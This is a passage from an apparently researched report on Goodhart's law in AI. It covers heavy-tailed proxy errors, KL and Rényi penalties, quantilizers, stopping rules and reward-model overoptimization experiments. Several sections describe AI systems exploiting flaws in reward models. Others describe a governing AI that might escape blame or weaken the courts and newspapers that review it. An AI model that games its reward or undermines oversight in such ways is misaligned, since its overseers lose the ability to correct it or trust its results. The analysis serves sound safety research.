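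For example, let V have a standard normal distribution, so that it exceeds 10 with probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Let the error always be at least 1 and exceed x with probability x⁻³, so that it exceeds 10 once in a thousand states. A score above 10 is then almost always due to error. Larger values of V also become rare much faster than larger errors do. A V above 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than one above 10, while an error above 11 is only about 25% rarer.

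We can calculate expected V at each threshold and compare it with the earlier case, where the error was also standard normal.

| Minimum score t | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, error with tail x⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A little selection raises expected V in both cases. With the heavy-tailed error, expected V peaks at a threshold of about 3 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

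The proxy that fails has a higher correlation with true value V across all states than the proxy with normal error (0.76 against 0.71), because its heavy-tailed error has a lower variance (0.75 against 1). People therefore could not have identified the worse proxy by checking these correlations.

To prove the theorem for heavy-tailed error, Kwa and colleagues divide the possible values of V into four ranges and show that none of them can move the average much:

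- V is very low. This is rare to begin with, and such a state would need an even larger error to pass the threshold.
- V is ordinary. The error has to supply nearly the whole score, but its tail is so flat that a state with V = 1 is hardly more likely to pass than one with V = 0. The distribution of V therefore keeps its shape.
- V and X are both moderately large. One huge error is much more likely than two moderate surprises.
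- V is close to t or above it. V's tail is too light for this to happen often.

The theorem for light-tailed error needs its strict condition. An error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x) is light-tailed by the usual definition, but the ratio in the condition stays at 1/e instead of approaching zero. A state with V = v passes the threshold with probability e^(−t) × e^v, so selection multiplies the relative frequency of each v by e^v however high t is. If V is standard normal, selection raises its average from 0 to 1, and more optimization doesn't raise it further.

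V may also have a heavy tail. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, the theorem applies with the roles reversed, so the error returns to its average and expected V grows without limit. If both have the tail x⁻³, an extreme score is about equally likely to come from an extraordinarily good state or from an ordinary one that the proxy overrated.

### Keeping close to a trusted system

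Developers of language models often train them to score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on human judgements of outputs. To stop the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, they usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of output x and P(x) is the trained model's. Training then aims for a high value of E[U] − βD, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

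Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as you like.

In the example with tail x⁻³, suppose training raises the probability of an error above t from t⁻³ to 10/t and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the average error rises by about 15 whatever t is. The KL divergence is about 0.15 when t is 1,000 and only 0.0003 when t is a million. In the second case, the model departs from its old behaviour in one output out of 100,000.

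If V is light-tailed, however, a limit on KL divergence also limits expected V, and as the divergence shrinks to zero, expected V returns to its starting level. For a standard normal V, a divergence of D allows an increase of at most √(2D), which is about 0.02 when D is 0.0003. The trained model can therefore earn an enormous reward with almost no gain in true value.

Kwa and colleagues extended the theorem from distributions of numbers to language models. The extension requires each action to have only one possible result and the reward to depend only on the final state. Text generation meets these conditions, because adding a word to a text has a predictable result and the reward model scores the finished text. Government fits them less well, because a policy such as a tax change has uncertain effects and people care about what happens to them along the way.

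Kwa and colleagues also found a favourable case, in which expected V under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This happens if V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U has a continuous distribution. They add in their discussion that V and X must be independent, although the theorem's wording omits this.

The unfavourable results show that bad policies exist but don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence without limit, and V might then grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits a flaw in the reward, and how severely. More severe exploits earn more reward while barely increasing the divergence. Once the exploits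 are severe enough, the AI loses less reward by lowering the quality of its answers than by exploiting the flaw less often.

A bounded proxy would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limit. Similarly, a governing AI might treat a flood that killed ten thousand people and one that killed a million as equally bad if both fell below its proxy's lower limit. The few reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, but this is weak evidence about measures of a whole civilization's welfare.

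Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty. Rényi divergence, for an order α greater than 1, is

(1 / (α − 1)) × log Σ Q(x) (P(x) / Q(x))^α.

Rényi divergence of order 2 penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example above, moving t from 1,000 to a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the Rényi divergence from about 11.5 to 18.4.

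The main theorem assumes that, for some positive K and θ, the probability that a reward under the original model exceeds x in size is at most 2e^(−(x/K)^θ). Normal rewards meet this assumption with θ = 2, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The average reward can then rise by no more than a multiple of (D + c)^(1/θ) plus a constant, where D is the Rényi divergence and c depends on α and θ. Power laws such as x⁻³ fall too slowly to meet the assumption for any θ.

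Zhang and colleagues apply the same method to best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n candidates from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also assume that the same random process turns rewards back into outputs before and after selection. The reward then grows no faster than roughly (log n)^(1/θ). If θ = ½, going from a thousand candidates to a million about quadruples this limit. If the tail were x⁻³, which their theorem excludes, the typical best score would grow about tenfold over the same range.

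These bounds apply to the proxy reward, not to true value. In the x⁻³ example, the expected V is about 1.1 for the best of ten states but only about 0.4 for the best of a thousand. Capping the rise in reward doesn't prevent this, since a modest rise can consist almost entirely of error.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between proxy and true value among the highest-scoring states. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so stricter selection reduces expected true value. All but one of their theorems assume that V and X are independent, and each covers particular distributions.

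In the simplest case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the average error is 0.1, expected V rises to 0.9 and then stays there however high the threshold goes, so further optimization neither helps nor harms.

When V and X are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the standard deviation of the error is a tenth of that of V, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate implies that the correlation remains useful until a process selects roughly the top one in 5 × 10²¹ states. Expected V still rises without limit, because the average can keep rising even when the proxy no longer reliably ranks the top states against each other. A falling correlation therefore does not by itself show that optimization has stopped helping.

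The strong form appears when V is bounded and the error follows a power law. Errors with tail x⁻³ that exceed some large number average 1.5 times that number. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem excludes this exact exponent for technical reasons, but the arithmetic is simple.) Suppose a state needs a score of at least 10 to pass. If its V is 0, it needs an error of at least 10, and its expected score if it passes is 15. If its V is 1, it needs an error of at least 9, and its expected score if it passes is 14.5. Among the states that pass, those with less true value tend to have higher scores. As the threshold rises, the expected V of passing states first rises, then falls back toward its value without optimization.

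For cases like this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective people should be. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, people should select no more narrowly than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, they could select the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, they would need a correlation of 0.99995.

This is not a general rule, though. In another example, V and the error both followed power laws, with V having the lighter tail, and the strong form appeared only when selection reached about one state in four million. When V had the heavier tail, the correlation among top states approached 1, so the proxy was an excellent guide.

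As long as V and X are independent, even the strong form cannot push expected V below its starting level, which is the expected V of a random draw. A state with higher V needs less error to pass any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a state with lower V. Selection can still lose the gains from milder optimization.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) classify cases of Goodhart's law without assuming independence. They call it benign if the proxy becomes less informative but true value still reaches its maximum, weak if true value stays below its maximum, and strong if true value goes to its minimum. Their "strong" is more severe than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, which requires only a negative correlation. The case with two normal distributions is benign, and the x⁻³ example is weak because expected V ends at its ordinary average.

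### When error depends on value

Independence means that the proxy's errors have the same distribution in wonderful states as in terrible ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice. Thomas suggested in an online comment that a weaker condition might be enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The error would have to be light-tailed at each value of V, and V itself would have to be reasonably well behaved.

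A counterexample shows that the most natural version of this idea is false. Let the true value V be standard normal. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true value, and exactly right about the best states.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, as does the comment where the example appeared, but it should be 1. A state can pass a high threshold t in two ways. Either V itself exceeds t, with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), or V lies between −1 and 1 and the error supplies the rest, with a probability that shrinks only like e^(−(t−1)²/8). For large t, nearly all the selected states therefore have V between −1 and 1. Within that range, a state with V = v is about e^(tv/4) times as likely to pass the threshold as one with V = 0, so the selected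 states concentrate near V = 1 as t grows. Expected V is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100.

With the corrected limit, this is no longer a case of catastrophic Goodhart, because people end up one standard deviation better off than average. But the example still shows that light-tailed, unbiased errors do not guarantee unlimited gains. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere and were independent of V, expected V would grow by about one unit for every five units of t, because the proxy would overrate some of the good states as well as some of the mediocre ones. Removing the errors about the best states stops this growth.

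The example also shows why the favourable theorem about KL penalties needs independence. The example meets every condition stated in the theorem, yet expected V approaches 1 as the penalty weakens.

Errors that depend on value can also do unlimited harm. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, V is never above zero, and very bad states are exponentially rare. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail thickens as V falls. The tail falls like x⁻⁴ at V = 0 and like x⁻³·¹ at V = −9. States near V = −9 are about 8,000 times rarer than states near V = 0 overall, but the thicker tail makes them more common among states with high enough scores. As scores rise further, even worse states predominate, and expected V falls without limit.

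This construction is artificial, but people could easily miss such a flaw in practice. If auditors compared the average error and variance of a governing AI's proxy on good and bad policies, they would find no difference between the two groups. The danger would come from extremely rare errors that are more common among the worst policies.

One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gave a more ordinary example. A smile on a human-looking face is usually a sign of a happy person, but it would not be in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than actual people. The reader added that an expert who can usually judge a proposal well might fail completely if the proposal contained superhuman manipulation. In both cases, the error changes because the world has moved into a new region, and treating the error as independent noise leaves out this reason to expect that change.

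### Whether harmful optimization is the default

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. They say that people can't express everything they want as a mathematical objective. They add that training doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies even the objective people write down, because it uses limited data, a limited class of models, and an imperfect search.

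They write that avoiding the strong form of Goodhart's law requires the error to have a thinner tail than true value. They consider this unlikely for complex human preferences, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They call the strong form a "plausible default" under continued optimization. Since nobody can write down true value, developers cannot calculate in advance where the harm begins, so they should stop optimizing early or restrict the capacity of their models.

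Maier and colleagues accept that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, so their claim about the default depends on the point about dimensions. That point is weaker than it seems, because the sum of separate light-tailed errors is still light-tailed, however many there are. Heavy tails need a further cause, such as one error making others larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest feedback between an algorithm and its environment, which is plausible for a system that governs the society it measures. The condition about thinner tails is also too strict. With two normal distributions, expected V grows without limit even if the error has a larger spread than V.

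Their claim that people can't locate the danger in advance is more convincing. In the x⁻³ example, expected V peaks at a threshold of about 3, but we can calculate this only because we know both distributions. To estimate the tail of the error, people would have to measure true value in states with very large errors, where they should trust their measurements least. This uncertainty doesn't make the strong form likely, but it means people can't rule it out by showing that a proxy has worked well so far.

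### What a civilization would be selecting from

To apply any of these theorems to a governing AI, we have to specify the distribution of states it selects from. One possibility is the range of policies that today's governments might propose. A typical policy in that range is ordinary, so catastrophic Goodhart would waste the optimization but leave people about as well governed as they are now. Another possibility is the set of all physically possible arrangements of matter. Nearly all of these contain no living people, so returning to the average would mean extinction.

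The name has caused confusion about this. A commenter objected that being no better off than at the start isn't very bad, and that an AI company might even find the result reassuring. The authors replied that they meant "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, not a global catastrophe. They added that for a superintelligent system, the right baseline might be a random state of the world, which would be a global catastrophe. But an AI that acts at random doesn't necessarily produce a random state of the world, as Marklund and colleagues' model illustrates. The theorem shows only that people gain nothing relative to the baseline, and how bad that is depends on the baseline.

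It is also unclear how closely planning resembles selection. An AI could generate candidate plans, score each one, and carry out the one with the highest score. If it scored a million plans a second for a century, it would consider about 3 × 10¹⁵ plans. If value and error were both standard normal, the chosen plan would score about 11 and have an expected V of nearly 6. If the error instead had the tail x⁻³, the chosen plan would score around 150,000 and have an expected V near zero. The theorems describe an infinite limit, but the failure in this example occurs long before that limit.

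A capable planner, however, would use what it knows about cause and effect to construct a high-scoring plan instead of drawing plans at random. This could take it to states that random sampling would never find. Planning could do much better than selection if producing true value is easier than exploiting a flaw in the proxy, and much worse if it is harder. The tails of the original distribution don't show which is easier, because they measure how often something happens by chance, not how hard it is to bring about on purpose.

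Plans also change the conditions that made a proxy accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.8, yet the version that the proxy ranked highest had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. Still, a governing AI would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it too would affect what people want.

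The theorems concern states that score far above ordinary ones on the proxy but, like the normal case, they do not cover the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. In a reply to comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors called that variant "overall more important" than the case the paper modelled. The paper assumed independent errors because earlier work had already formalized the conflict over resources, and the aim was to find out whether optimization could fail even without such a conflict.

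A real civilization is finite, so its proxy score and the errors in it probably have upper limits. Kwa and colleagues note that no bounded quantity is strictly heavy-tailed, but they treat one as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. Suppose the errors in the x⁻³ example could not exceed 100 and V still had no upper limit. As the threshold rose, expected V would peak at a threshold of about 3, then stay close to its ordinary average until the threshold approached 100. It would eventually grow without limit, because scores far above 100 would require real value. An AI that optimized harder would do worse over most of the range from 3 to 100, and one that ran out of feasible states within that range would never reach the later gains.

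## Formal results on limited optimization and repeated correction

If people can't calculate in advance where optimization turns harmful, they could limit how hard a governing AI optimizes, or keep revising the proxy it optimizes while it works. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches. How well a limit works depends on how good the behaviour people start from is, and revision works only if people can tell whether life is getting better.

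### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to the maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, called the base, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in the base.

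The limit on harm follows in three steps:

1. Let γ(a) be the base's probability of action a. The quantilizer takes a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and with probability zero otherwise.
2. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base.
3. Let c(a) be the harm that a does, measured in any way that never goes below zero. Summing over all actions, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a), which is 1/q times the expected harm of the base.

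The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the limit covers harms that nobody has thought of. This is useful when the proxy omits things that people can't list. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that guarantee this limit.

The railway junction from the earlier models illustrates the limit. The proxy there was right about three of the switch settings but gave its highest score to the fourth, which made the trains crash. Suppose human signallers choose that setting once in a million times and usually let both trains go straight. A maximizer would crash the trains every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would crash them once in 10,000 times and otherwise let both go straight. That is a hundred times the signallers' crash rate, the most the limit allows. But if the base chose among the four settings at random, a quarter of its choices would cause crashes,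 and the same quantilizer would crash the trains every time.

Best-of-n selection gives similar protection. A system can choose an action a only if a is among the n candidates drawn from the base, which happens with probability at most nγ(a), so expected harm is at most n times that of the base. This is easy when the base is a language model writing short answers, but much harder when the actions are national budgets and the base has to behave like a competent government. In comments on an article about risk-averse AIs by the research organization Forethought, one of that proposal's authors said that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

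Quantilizers also partly address the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. As MIRI points out, maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the people whose behavior makes up the base distribution would almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This protection would weaken in a society whose officials routinely commissioned powerful AI systems, because doing so would then be common in the base distribution.

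### Many decisions in a row

A governing AI would make a great many decisions. Suppose each decision by trusted officials carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, meaning a collapse from which civilization never recovers. With q = 0.01, each of the quantilizer's decisions carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. If it makes 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

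The officials would have run a risk of about 1% over the same number of decisions. At ten major decisions a day, the AI would reach 10,000 in less than three years.

The 63% is a ceiling, which the AI reaches only if every ruinous decision ranks in the top hundredth on the proxy. If ruinous decisions are spread evenly through the ranking, the AI is exactly as safe as the officials. We need to know whether ruinous decisions tend to score unusually well on the proxy, the question the theorems about tails were meant to settle. Without that knowledge, the only ways to bring the ceiling down to 1% are to set q = 1, which means no optimization at all, or to find officials who are a hundred times safer.

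Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where harm can build up over several decisions. The following example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a government would become a dictatorship if it postponed an election, dismissed the judges who objected, and closed the newspapers that reported it. If trusted officials would take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others, they would take all three only one time in a million. If the proxy ranks each step highest when it comes up, perhaps because each makes the next target easier to meet, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is certain to take all three. The quantilizer is only a hundred times as likely as the officials to take each step, but a million times as likely to take all three.

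Quantilizing over whole plans would prevent this. If the AI chose one plan for the next thirty years from the best hundredth of the plans that officials might follow, the three-step path to dictatorship would have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. But the AI would also optimize much less. People would live under something like the best of a hundred ordinary governments, a real improvement for most countries but far less than they might hope for from a superhuman AI. Someone would also have to model thirty years of trusted government in enough detail to draw samples from it.

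That becomes harder as the world changes. The habits of today's officials are a guide to sensible behaviour today, but might be of little use in an economy a thousand times larger. Developers could update the base by training it on the AI's own recent decisions, but each update would allow another hundredfold increase in harm. After two updates, the ceiling would be a million times the original risk. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to a world that the AI isn't rapidly transforming.

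### Satisficers with a threshold

A satisficer might choose at random among all actions that score at least t on its proxy. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues use this selection rule, so their results on expected true value above a threshold apply to such a satisficer. If it draws its actions from a trusted base, it is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the base that passes the threshold.

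We can see both properties in the earlier example where true value is normal and the error has the tail x⁻³.

| Minimum score t | Share of the base that passes | Most that harm can multiply | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 10 times | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 90 | 90 times | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 940 times | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 times | 0.03 |

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 does about as well as a satisficer can with any threshold. With a threshold of 100, the same design gets almost nothing of value and has almost no guarantee against harm. We therefore learn little about an AI's safety from knowing it is a satisficer unless we also know how high its threshold is.

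A fixed threshold can become harder to meet when conditions change. Suppose a governing AI must choose policies it predicts will produce 3% economic growth. In a good year, half the policies officials might try would pass, so harm could at most double. In a deep recession, perhaps one in 10,000 would pass, and harm could increase up to 10,000-fold. The AI would optimize hardest in a crisis, when conditions were least familiar. A quantilizer with a fixed q wouldn't optimize harder in a crisis, but it might choose a policy that left the country in recession.

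*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) calculates the best threshold when some states report false rewards. Its agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one state in a hundred reports a false reward. In the worst case, every false state passes the threshold and is worthless. At least a share 1 − δ of all states passes, so the average true reward is at least

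δ × (1 − 0.01/(1 − δ)).

This guarantee is 0.49 for a threshold of 0.5, rises to 0.81 for a threshold of 0.9, and falls to zero for a threshold of 0.99. Under the paper's rule, the best threshold is one minus the square root of the share of false states, which is 0.9 here. People would need to know that share to use the rule. The agent also has to visit every state before choosing, which a governing AI couldn't do safely because some of the states would be disasters.

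### Updating the proxy

People could instead let the AI optimize a flawed proxy for a while and then replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this in the second half of their paper. People review the world at regular intervals, and each time they can keep the proxy, change it, or switch the AI off.

Without further assumptions, switching the AI off immediately gives the best guarantee. Before the first review, the AI might gain a tiny amount of a tracked feature while destroying a huge amount of an untracked one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers an untracked feature only when doing so frees resources for a tracked one.

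A feature's sensitivity is how much true value rises for each extra unit of resources put into it. If the proxy tracks the most sensitive features, small gains on the proxy are guaranteed to be gains in true value. As the AI puts more resources into those features, their sensitivities usually fall and other features overtake them, so people have to update the proxy. The guarantee holds if the AI changes the world slowly enough between reviews, and it ends when the most sensitive tracked and untracked features are equally sensitive.

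The society with happiness x and beauty y shows why the speed matters. Its budget is still 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and its true value is x + y. Suppose it starts at (4, 2), where true value is 6. A unit of budget adds four times as much true value when spent on beauty as when spent on happiness, so people tell the AI to maximize beauty. If they review its work each time beauty rises by half a unit, they see true value rise from 6 to 6.34, 6.58 and then 6.62, close to the maximum of 6.64. At that point a unit of budget adds more true value when spent on happiness, so they change the proxy.

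If they review its work only after beauty has risen by two units, they find the society at (2, 4), where true value is 6 again. They see that happiness is now too low and change the proxy. By the next review, the AI has returned the society to (4, 2). They could repeat this forever without gaining anything, even though they measured everything accurately and made the right correction each time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for an AI that can keep features fixed. If people tell the AI at each review to trade the least sensitive feature against the most sensitive one, and it leaves all the others unchanged, repeated updates lead to the best feasible state. But keeping everything else constant in a civilization would be extremely difficult, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown. They add that the AI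 must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

Neth objects that to find the sensitivities, people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, but they used a proxy because they couldn't do that. He also considers the proof's Compactness assumption too strong. He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing. People could also use several proxies and require the AI to do well on all of them, although even a large set could omit something that nobody knows how to measure.

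### Stopping before value falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that doesn't require people to measure true value along the way. The rule applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. Plotted as points, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward increases steadily in one direction through this solid, and the proxy reward's direction differs from the true reward's by an angle θ. An AI that optimizes the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and both rewards rise as long as θ is less than 90°. When the AI reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along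 the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the AI's path has turned away from the proxy's direction by an angle φ. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is θ away on the other side of the proxy's, so the angle between it and the path is φ + θ. The true reward can fall only if this total is more than 90°. People should therefore stop the AI when φ exceeds 90° − θ, which happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. If people know that the proxy is off by at most 30°, they should stop when it is rising at less than half its maximum rate. If it is off by at most 10°, they can wait until the rate has fallen to about 17% of the maximum.

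Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward fell after an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule stops the AI as soon as any of the possible true rewards might fall, even if most would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the AI could request more information instead of stopping, which would combine their rule with updates to the proxy.

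If people underestimate θ, the rule may not protect them, while overestimating it only makes them stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned or from expert judgements of true reward. Experts could judge true reward for a warehouse robot, but for a governing AI they would have to judge ways of running a civilization that nobody has tried, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. The calculation is also difficult. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path even in their small worlds.

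### "Chill optimization"

Neth considers a less demanding strategy that he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can for true value and let the AI optimize it. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not to measure it. If true value starts to fall, they stop the AI, try to build a better proxy, and begin again.

This strategy may never reach the best state, and it may not produce any improvement, because true value could fall from the start. But it would prevent a long decline if people noticed the fall and could act on it. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, but notes that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing measure. For AI, he thinks it is probably easier to make sure a system lets people switch it off than to find the best proxy for every state, though he says that a system's letting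 people do so is not guaranteed.

His main objections are that people may be unable to tell whether true value is rising or falling if it depends on things they can't measure, and that even a good measure may be too noisy to help. Suppose true value falls by 0.1 points a year, and people's annual estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. They would need about 27 years of estimates before the downward trend was twice its standard error, a common test for whether a trend is real.

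Harm may also be delayed. Suppose each year's policies add 1 point of value immediately and take away 3 points twenty years later. Value rises for twenty years. People stop the AI at the first sign of decline, but the policies already adopted cause another nineteen years of losses. The society gains 20 points and loses 60, so it ends up 40 points worse off even though it followed the strategy perfectly.

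The last difficulty is working out why value is falling. A drought, a hostile state or a new disease could make life worse while the AI was doing good, and stopping it would then remove its help when people needed it most. A harmful AI could also escape blame, because there would usually be another plausible cause. People could look for the cause by comparing regions with and without the AI, but only if a world government left some regions under other rule.

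### Drift and correction

A simple model can combine accumulating errors with regular review. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let E be the total error in how a governing AI runs society, measured in points. Each decision adds d points, and a review after each decision removes a share c of the error that was already there, so

new E = (1 − c) × E + d.

Error stops growing when each review removes as much error as each decision adds, or cE = d. It therefore settles at d/c. The results below use d = 0.1 points.

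| Share removed by each review (c) | Error after 1,000 decisions | Level at which error settles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 63 points | 100 points |
| 0 | 100 points | never settles |

Even weak reviews can prevent unlimited drift. Removing one twentieth of the error each time keeps it at 2 points for as long as the AI governs. People could live with an imperfect AI if they could tolerate 2 points of error and never stopped reviewing its work.

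The pace of the AI's decisions matters as much as the quality of review. If the AI made ten times as many decisions between reviews, 1 point of new error would build up before each review instead of 0.1, and error would settle at 20 points. Faster economic growth could have this effect if human institutions kept reviewing policy at their present speed.

A more serious problem is that people can remove only the errors they can detect. Suppose half of each decision's error affects things people measure and half affects things they don't. The measured error settles at 1 point, so people might think they are governed very well, while the unmeasured error grows by 0.05 points with every decision and reaches 50 points after 1,000 decisions. Neth's objection that people may not know whether true value is falling therefore applies to any scheme of regular correction, however frequent the reviews.

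Developers could also instruct an AI to be cautious. In this model, an instruction to prefer reversible actions would raise c, because people could undo more of the errors they found. An instruction to prefer predictable outcomes would help less. It would make errors vary less between decisions, but a perfectly predictable policy can still do the same small harm every time. Neither instruction would remove error that nobody had noticed.

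In the model so far, reviews work equally well however large the error is. In practice, a badly wrong AI might give people worse information, or weaken the courts and newspapers that could expose its mistakes. Suppose the share of error that each review removes falls steadily from 5% when there is no error to zero when error reaches 10 points. With d = 0.1, error settles at about 2.8 points. But if a war or some other shock pushed it above about 7.2 points, each review would remove less than each decision added, and error would grow without limit.

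In this version, reviews remove at most 0.125 points per decision, and they remove that much only when error is at 5 points. If d rose from 0.1 to 0.13, error would not settle at any level. A civilization could therefore go from stable government to unlimited drift after a fairly small increase in its AI's rate of mistakes.

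## Experiments on models trained against imperfect rewards

Optimizing a proxy can help or harm, depending on the errors in the proxy, and we can't learn what those errors are from theorems. Researchers can measure some of them in language models, because developers already train these models against a proxy.

The standard experiment has three steps. Researchers train a reward model on pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better. They then use the reward model's score as a proxy for quality and optimize a language model's answers for it, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning. Finally, they rescore the answers with a more trustworthy measure and plot both scores against the amount of optimization. If the proxy score keeps rising while the other score falls, they call the result overoptimization.

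Collecting enough human ratings would be expensive, so most researchers instead use a second, "gold" reward model to label the pairs that train the proxy and to give the final scores. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the gap between human preferences and a neural network of limited size, which cannot capture their full complexity.

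### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell.

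Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how soon it turns down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β while keeping α the same would double the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on selections from up to 60,000.

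For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d). β shrank steadily as the proxy reward model grew, so larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves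 may not hold for systems that can.

When value and error are independent and normally distributed, expected true value always rises with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so these assumptions don't describe even these small systems. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra words stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

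### What a gold model leaves out

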